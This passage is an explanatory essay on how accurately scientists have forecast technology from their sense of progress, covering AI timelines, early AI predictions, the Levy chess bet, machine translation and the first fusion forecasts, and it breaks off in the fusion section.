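# How well leading scientists forecast technology from their own sense of progress

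## What a forecast from felt progress is and how to score it

A felt-progress forecast is a prediction of when something will happen, based on a researcher's impression of how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go. Researchers have predicted the arrival of human-level AI, fusion power and driverless cars this way, without fitting a curve to data. For example, in the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led self-driving work at Tesla, why AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would need a decade to work properly, rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy said he was extrapolating from about 15 years in the field, where he had watched other people's predictions come true or fail. He thought the problems looked solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like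 a decade to me".

That answer contains three judgements. The first is how far the field had come. Agents impressed Karpathy and he used them daily, but they could not learn continuously or operate a computer well, and he thought them "cognitively lacking". The second is the goal, which for him was an agent that a firm would hire as it would an employee or an intern. The third is the pace, which he judged from his years at Tesla. There he came to think of reliability as a "march of nines", in which each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% takes the same amount of work. He guessed that his team got through two or three nines in five years. At that speed, the four further nines between 90% and 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years. Karpathy did not do this calculation in the interview, but it is one way to turn an impression of pace into a date once the goal is fixed.

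A judgement of how far the field has come can go out of date very quickly. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. By March 2026, he had typed practically no code since December (Fortune, 2026). *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes many other experts whose views swung in the same months. One of the impressions behind Karpathy's forecast of a decade thus lasted about two months. The forecast itself remains open until 2035, because he gave no new date in either account of his change of mind, and a programmer delegating code is some way from a firm hiring an agent in place of a person.

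### From a share of the distance to a date

A fractional progress estimate is a researcher's judgement of what share of the distance to a goal their field has covered in a given time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the wording of one such question, in which the researcher pictures three levels: where the area stood when they began working in it, where it stands now, and where it would have to be for software to match human ability. The share is the distance from the starting level to the present one, divided by the distance from the starting level to the goal.

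Turning the share into a date takes one line of arithmetic. If a field covered a share *f* of the distance in *t* years, the whole distance takes *t*/*f* years at the same pace. Subtracting the *t* years already spent leaves

years left = *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years. He then asked other researchers the same question. At 5%, the formula gives 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 more years. At 10% it gives 180 years, and at 20%, 80 years.

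All of this assumes a steady pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles every 20 years, and had been doing so while the field covered its first 5%. The field then covers another 10% of the distance in the next 20 years, 20% in the 20 after that, and 40% in the following 20. It is 75% of the way there after those 60 years, and the last quarter takes about eight more. The total time left is about 68 years, compared with 380 at a steady pace. In general, when the doubling period equals *t*, the time left is *t* × log₂((1 + *f*)/(2*f*)).

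| Share covered in the past 20 years | Years left at a steady pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 68 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 |

Researchers probably can't feel the difference between being 5% and 10% of the way to a goal that nobody has reached, yet at a steady pace that difference changes the forecast date by 200 years. Their impression of whether progress is speeding up matters even more, since it moves the date by over three centuries in the 5% case. At a doubling pace, the shares in the table give dates only 36 years apart. Two researchers can therefore agree closely about the state of their field and forecast very different dates, or disagree about its state and forecast similar ones.

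A steady-pace forecast can also go wrong because of the unit used to measure progress. Suppose £1,000 grows by 7% a year towards a target of £1 million. After 68 years it has reached £100,000, about a tenth of the target, so the steady-pace formula predicts more than 600 further years, when only 34 are left. Someone who counted multiplications by ten instead of pounds would have put the sum two thirds of the way there and got the date right. Karpathy's nines are a similar unit. He believes each nine takes the same amount of work, which makes it reasonable to assume a constant pace. A researcher who feels that the field is "5% of the way" has usually not said what the 5% is a percentage of.

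### Other ways to reach a date

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies the methods behind AI predictions and distinguishes expert judgement from several kinds of model. A trend model fits a curve to measured data and extends it without explaining what drives the trend. The paper's example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. A causal model starts from the forces at work, so different facts would lead to a different conclusion.

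The simplest trend models need the same three inputs as Karpathy's answer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) present one that forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a goal of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

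Some of these inputs are only partly measured, so felt progress enters the trend model too. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo had two sources. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave results between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, and an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4. He settled on 2. Starting from 4 would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, would push it back to spring 2030. The employee surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he lengthened it to five, partly because colleagues had a "subjective sense" that growth was slower. Errors in these inputs shift the date by years rather than centuries because the model assumes that uplift grows exponentially all the way to the goal, so the forecast's precision depends on that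 growth not flattening.

Choosing the threshold that counts as success also takes judgement. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an expert who expects AI once computers reach a certain power and uses Moore's law to work out when that will be. The claim that this much power is enough rests only on the expert's word. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also used a threshold set by judgement. Its forecast relied at the time on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. (This is different from the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to.) Kokotajlo had required a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability for an Automated Coder, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. If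 the doubling time stays constant at his estimate of four months, the cut alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what time horizon matched their goal, or whether any finite one did.

The choice of measure matters less, at least for the date. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% reliability from about twelve hours to seven. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of three months. A wrong threshold can cause a larger error, because nobody can measure the threshold in advance.

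Forecasting from base rates replaces a judgement of how far the field has come with a judgement of which cases are comparable. Tom Davidson, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy, treated the years, researchers and computing power spent on AI as a run of trials that had all failed so far, and asked how likely success was by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such runs, gives about 20% if each year since 1956 counts as one trial, but it assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI. With more sensible starting points Davidson arrived at about 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

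Causal models break the forecast into more parts. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed such forecasts, describes a model by Ajeya Cotra that uses the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing a human-like intelligence would need, then estimates when someone could afford it. The estimates of computing range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, so the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster weights them. Simulations such as the full model of Lifland and colleagues add feedback, with AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. A reader who disagrees with a causal model can at least find the number they dispute and change it, which isn't possible with a forecast based only on a feeling.

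### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it makes a claim that could turn out false. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study the text to learn what would count as one. The crudest score is whether the event happened by the stated date, which treats an event that came a year late the same as one that came a century late. The error in years is more informative, especially when compared with the forecast horizon, because a ten-year error is bad for a five-year forecast but good for a fifty-year one. If the event still hasn't happened, the error so far is only a minimum.

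Some forecasts can be scored before their date arrives. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped write, and estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the speed it described. At that rate, something due after two years would take about three. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

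Forecasts given as probabilities need other measures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they put at 10% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, so a single date for human-level AI cannot be called well or badly calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the days when rain is more likely from the days when it is less likely.

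The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. It rewards forecasts that are calibrated and that separate likely events from unlikely ones. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their most aggressive model, run in August 2026, assigned a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They later inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that the factor had reached about 1.7. If that is right, a forecast of 4% scores (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the factor had stayed below 1.7, the 4% forecast would have scored 0.0016.

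One bad score doesn't show that a forecasting method is bad. If a forecaster gives 4% to each of 25 different events and one happens, that forecast scores badly, but the forecaster's average score is 0.038 and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In this case the outcome is also an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3x to 3x.

A forecaster's score should be compared with a baseline. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a forecaster who scores worse than that has done worse than someone with no knowledge of the subject. A harder baseline is the base rate, or the assumption that last year's trend continues. Experts can also be compared with people who lack their training. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of AI and found that, excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions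 and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Most of the predictions could not yet be judged, so the similar spread does not prove that the experts were no better, but it gives no sign that they were.

### Demonstration, product and wide use

Whether a forecast was right can depend on which of three milestones it is scored against. A demonstration is a technology working under conditions its makers have chosen. A working product does the job reliably for customers, at a price they will pay. Wide use means that the technology has changed how most people do a task. Karpathy's account of driverless cars covers all three. He mentions a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, which made him think the product was very close. In 2025 he still considered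 the job unfinished, because by self-driving he means a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. A 1980 prediction of "self-driving cars by 1990" would be correct if a demonstration like the 1986 truck were enough, but at least 35 years too early under Karpathy's definition.

Karpathy attributes the gap between demonstration and product to the damage a failure can do. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and a car or a banking system needs several more. Patel disputed how far this applies to AI in general, arguing that current models already have common sense that the makers of driverless cars had to build from scratch, and that running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy accepted much of the point about cost, but doubted that models get common sense without further work.

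Tests of AI are mostly near the demonstration end. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have answers a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI could do everyone's day of work, because most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people and cannot be scored automatically. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a related objection to the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues: evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not show that it will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

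The choice of goal can move a single forecaster's date by a decade or more. In November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

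## Early AI and machine translation, 1950 to 1973

Nearly all the deadlines that AI researchers set in the 1950s and 1960s have passed, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened. Several of these forecasts became stock examples of expert overconfidence, though some popular versions are inaccurate. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who found the original texts for Open Philanthropy, concluded that people often exaggerate the hype in the best-known quotations, although some of the field's founders did expect human-level AI within a few decades.

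### Turing's fifty years

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

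Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he did estimate how much storage a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for the imitation game. The Manchester computer he worked on held about 165,000. He expected engineers to close that gap and thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could write roughly 10⁹ in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". This calculation doesn't support his fifty-year forecast, because he started from fifty years and worked out how many programmers it would take. To speed up the work, he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, which is closer to how developers now train language models.

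Language models met Turing's condition about a quarter of a century late. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 with its best instructions passed as human in 49.7% of games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people. Interrogators in these tests talked to one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine than Turing's version, with a person and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona, both above Turing's 30%.

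That threshold is low, however. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games in the same study, and 27% of those against participants recruited online. It therefore came within a few percentage points of meeting a forecast for 2000. A slightly different threshold or group of interrogators could move the date when the forecast was met by decades.

Turing made a second, less well-known forecast in a 1952 BBC broadcast. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports. The interrogators in 2025 could ask whatever they liked, though only for five minutes. If a five-minute test counts, Turing's 1950 forecast was about 25 years too early and his 1952 forecast was at least 27 years too late.

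### The founders' forecasts

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten people work on AI for two months the following summer (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, 1955). The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these by the end of the summer. They wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the capacity of computers.

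The forecast was worded so loosely that it could hardly fail. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program that proved theorems in logic. This was arguably a significant advance, although they had built it beforehand. The organisers clearly hoped for more. Muehlhauser cites a 2006 recollection by John McCarthy, one of the four organisers, that the workshop fell short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal very wrong, since all the tasks it named took far longer than the organisers had supposed.

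They also argue that in 1955 the Dartmouth proposal's forecast would have looked like the most reliable one available. The proposers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who helped design IBM's 701 computer. They had often made progress on complicated problems by building simple models first, and the new problems looked similar. Computers could already do mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that reading English would be harder. But there were also grounds for doubt. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and the early successes might have been the easy ones. The 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, and Turing had estimated that the imitation game alone would need over 13,000 times as much. Anyone who thought such a machine could be made intelligent had to assume that most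 of the brain's processing was wasted.

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published text of a speech Simon gave in November 1957, contains four predictions for the next ten years. They are a clear case of forecasting from a sense of progress, because Simon based them on recent developments and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), one program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another found proofs in logic. Others designed small electric motors, played fair draughts, composed music in the style of Palestrina or played chess at a rudimentary level. Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

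| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| Critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" | David Cope's program, which composed in the style of Bach, impressed some musicians by the 1990s, but there is no agreed test |
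| Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements about them | This has not happened, though many psychologists use computer models |

The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, and the theorem prediction took at least 39. Turing's fifty-year forecast took about 75, a much smaller error relative to its horizon. The theorem also illustrates a distinction that Armstrong and colleagues draw between "grind", where steady effort reliably produces results, and insight, where progress requires an idea nobody has had. They used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example where nobody could predict when a solution would come.

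Simon's most quoted claim is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay, which makes the deadline 1980 rather than 1985. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) treats that argument as the centre of the essay. The argument does not weaken the technical claim much, because people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where machines beat them by least, even if machines could do every job. Read literally, the claim was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong in 2026. Simon's economic forecast was more accurate. He expected people to keep work such as operating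 earth-moving machinery, handling objects in rough surroundings and serving customers face to face, and they still do most of it.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". His evidence was that machines could play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics and deal with sentences in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers could play superb chess but could not follow a children's story. The first prediction is at least arguable as of 2026, about thirty years after the deadline.

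In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. After eleven more years of research, his estimate of the time remaining had grown from about 20 years to 24.

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Muehlhauser collects the reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it at once, wrote a long rebuttal and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place.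 The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky remembered thinking that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years, a much vaguer view, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981. What Minsky believed in 1970 is therefore uncertain, and the quotation shouldn't count against him. Darrach also reported that many of Minsky's colleagues said "give us 15 years". That forecast would be just as wrong, but it comes from the same unreliable article.

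### The chess bet

Chess had a clear measure of success. In 1968 David Levy, who became an International Master the following year, beat McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it would not, according to the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*. McCarthy accepted after consulting Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher. Michie, Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki later joined the bet and more than doubled the stake, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

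The researchers had some reason for confidence. Mac Hack, an MIT program, could already beat some good amateurs, and in 1970 Darrach wrote that within four or five years it would "probably master the masters". Levy saw no point in playing a challenge match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In August 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ to 1½ (Chesspedia, *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*) and won the bet.

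Levy then erred in the other direction. In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right by a year, as the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989. But he also speculated that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 24 years later. Even in 1984, 13 years before that match, experts on a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

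Levy's stated reason was a "lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". He may well have been right about the concepts. Deep Blue mostly searched through possible moves, as earlier programs had, but it searched around 200 million positions a second. Levy judged the pace of the field by its ideas and missed the effect of faster machines. McCarthy's side, which judged it by what programs had recently become able to do, expected too much too soon.

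### The doubters

The famous forecasts don't represent the whole field. Most early publications on AI give no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write their views down. The earliest survey he found dates from 1972, when Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. It had not happened by 2022, so most of the forecasts were too early, but only about a quarter matched the sort of timetable that Simon and Minsky had published. Many respondents had seen those early predictions fail by 1972, so the survey does not show what researchers believed in 1960.

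Two prominent scientists voiced doubts about AI at a panel discussion in 1961. John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers and described what they did badly. McCarthy objected that his picture was "static". Minsky pointed out that IBM's 704 computer was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years earlier. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and "Will I live so long?" Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, told the panel that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

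The most detailed critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He described a repeating cycle in which researchers had an early success, made large claims, met unexpected difficulties and were disappointed. He thought computers could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language. He also argued that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things, and that programs worked quite differently. Armstrong and colleagues call these points astonishingly prescient for 1965. The optimism did fade, and good chess programs took another decade or more, although the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967.

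Dreyfus went wrong when he treated these difficulties as a limit. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to turn to machines that were not digital. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh respond by listing what digital computers had since done: they had beaten everyone at chess, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language models have since removed most of the remaining grounds for his doubt about ambiguity. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus on the grounds that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, in which people wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. On that reading he was largely right, since the systems that finally coped with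 ordinary language learned from examples. But he did not predict that learning from examples would work on ordinary digital machines.

A reader of *AI prediction case study 2* objected that Dreyfus deserves little credit, because anyone can always answer "never" and be right about each technology until it arrives. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also correctly explained why the programs of 1965 would fail. This is a good reply for 1965, but it is easier to make in hindsight. The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked AI in 1961, partly by appealing to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found his arguments so weak that he stopped reading after four chapters. Because Taube also thought the optimists were wrong, a government official who trusted outside critics in general would have been right about the decade for poor reasons. Muehlhauser guesses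 that fifteen hours spent mostly with the optimists might have persuaded him at the time, but that forty hours of careful study would probably have left him closer to Shannon and Pierce.

### Machine translation

Machine translation went through the same cycle slightly earlier. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. The team had chosen the sentences, many of them about organic chemistry, to suit those words and rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence" (1957 to 1959) computers might well be translating in important areas of several languages.

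Whether Dostert was right depends on what counts as success. When his university's project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the job took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. From 1964, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used uncorrected translations from the Georgetown system to find out roughly what Russian papers contained. That use came five to seven years later than Dostert predicted, and translations good enough to publish came at least half a century later than he predicted.

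Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who at MIT had been the first person to work full time on machine translation, had concluded by 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about a boy looking for his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. The grammar fits either meaning, but readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. A translating machine would therefore need an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving it one "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. He recommended that researchers aim for rough translations, or for machines that helped human translators.

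In 1963 Shannon reached a milder version of the same conclusion. He called the results so far "mediocre" and wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that first-rate translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning". He expected this to take time and significant innovation, but did not call it impossible.

The US government then asked for an independent assessment. Pierce chaired the committee, known as ALPAC, which reported in 1966. It measured the demand for translation, the number of translators available, and the cost and speed of the work. It also tested quality by having readers score sentences from human and machine translations of Russian scientific writing for how easy they were to understand. The readers then compared each sentence with the original, or with a careful translation of it, and marked how much information was missing. The human translations did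 better on both scales. The committee concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". US government funding for translation projects collapsed.

ALPAC also printed samples of recent machine translation and invited readers to compare them with the sentences from 1954. The older ones were easier to read, despite twelve years of further research, because the 1954 team had picked its own sentences, while the recent systems were translating whatever scientists had written. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

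Bar-Hillel's argument held for a long time. In the 1990s researchers began to replace hand-written rules with statistics drawn from large collections of translated text, and in 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks. The output became much more fluent, but the service still often mistranslated sentences like the one about the pen. Large language models now usually translate such sentences correctly. Training on huge amounts of text gives them much of the background knowledge that Bar-Hillel rightly said a good translator needs but wrongly thought a machine could not acquire.

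Machine translation without human help is now often of high quality for everyday prose in widely spoken languages. It is still worse for languages with little written material online. The organisers of an annual contest, the Conference on Machine Translation, subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In 2025 they chose harder texts, had professionals mark the errors, and called the result *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Machine translation therefore reached Dostert's goal about six decades after his deadline, and about six decades after Bar-Hillel said it never would.

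### Why early success misled them

These forecasters had all seen machines succeed at small, selected problems, and they took that success as a sign of how far the field had come. The theorem-proving program behind Simon's confidence proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic, but nobody knew how much closer this brought the field to proving something important and new. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling this the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple working system is the first step towards an intelligent one.

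Each step of progress in chess and translation takes more work than the last because the possibilities multiply. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35. With plain search, a computer ten times faster gains less than one extra move. In translation, a sentence of twenty words with three possible meanings each has about 3.5 billion combinations. The Georgetown team avoided this problem by keeping the vocabulary small and giving each word very few translations. A program with 25,000 words could therefore easily have taken far more than a hundred times the work of their 250-word demonstration.

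People also ranked problems by how hard they were for humans. Most children learn to read in a few years, while logic and chess take years of study, so machines that could do logic seemed to be past the difficult part. Armstrong and colleagues add that the Dartmouth group understood ideas such as language and abstraction informally and could capture a little of them in a formal model, so they assumed the rest would follow. The assumption was understandable in 1955 but less so by the mid-1960s, because Bar-Hillel had described the mistake in 1960. He wrote that translation researchers had believed a working system was close because they had solved many problems quickly, but that these were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

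### Whether a measured trend would have done better

Forecasters of machine translation had no trend to extrapolate, because nobody measured translation quality consistently before ALPAC. The committee's comparison with 1954 suggests that consistent measurements over time, made on unselected text, would have started low and risen slowly. Even a slow trend would have been useful, because it would have contradicted the impression of rapid progress.

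Computer memory did grow at a measurable rate. Turing's Manchester machine held about 165,000 bits in 1950, and Darrach reported that the largest standard computer on the market in 1970 held about 36 million, so capacity doubled roughly every 2.6 years. Extending the trend gives the following dates for the sizes Turing discussed.

| Memory assumed necessary | Year in which the 1950–1970 trend reaches it |
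|---|---|
| 10⁹ bits (Turing's guess for the imitation game) | 1982 |
| 10¹⁰ bits (lowest estimate for the brain) | 1991 |
| 10¹⁵ bits (highest estimate for the brain) | 2034 |

A trend model based on Turing's own guess of the memory needed would have given a date about forty years too early, a larger error than in his original forecast. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's 2025 test, has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. The trend reaches that size around 2015. Someone in 1970 who had known how much memory was needed could have come within about ten years of the right date, but nobody knew, and plausible estimates differed by a factor of a million. Hans Moravec faced the same difficulty when he later extended trends in computing power to predict when computers would match the brain. In 1963 Shannon warned that forecasters are too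 cautious because they tend to think in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. This was good advice about computers, but following it would have made the early forecasts of AI even more optimistic.

AI also lacked conceptual breakthroughs, as well as money and memory. In 1977 McCarthy said that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and estimated the wait at five to 500 years. Forecasters cannot use hardware trends to predict when such breakthroughs will come.

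Chess was the exception because its players have numerical ratings, and so did programs once they began to enter tournaments in 1967. Mac Hack reached a rating of about 1,500 that year, and Chess 4.7 was a little above 2,000 when Levy beat it in 1978, a gain of about 45 points a year. World champions of the 1970s were rated between 2,700 and 2,800. A straight line drawn through the two program ratings in 1978 would have reached that range between about 1992 and 1995, a few years before Deep Blue won. Two points make a weak trend, and Simon and Newell had no ratings to work from in 1957. But the line would have been more accurate than either McCarthy's forecast of ten years or Levy's dismissal of a computer champion as science fiction. The line also required no guess about a threshold, because the champion's rating was on the same scale as the program's.

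## Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. Nuclei repel each other, so a reactor has to heat its fuel to around 100 million degrees for enough of them to join. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. Most experiments hold the plasma in a magnetic field. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before the pellet flies apart. Physicists have forecast fusion power since the 1950s. Like the chess programmers, and unlike most early AI researchers, they were later able to measure how far they still had to go.

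### The first deadlines

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". According to IAEA (2008), a booklet on the history of fusion by the UN's nuclear agency, he reasoned that nothing in known physics ruled it out and that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi first ran a controlled chain reaction in uranium. By 1955 the Soviet Union had a small uranium power station, so fission had gone from laboratory to electricity in about 12 years. Bhabha was in effect using a base rate from a single case, and fission was a poor comparison because neutrons carry no charge and can enter a uranium nucleus without heating.

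Time reported that Bhabha had forecast useful electric power from fusion by 1975, and Bhabha insisted that he was being conservative. Two days after his speech, John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, said that nobody could forecast when fusion power would come, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power* (Press, 1955).

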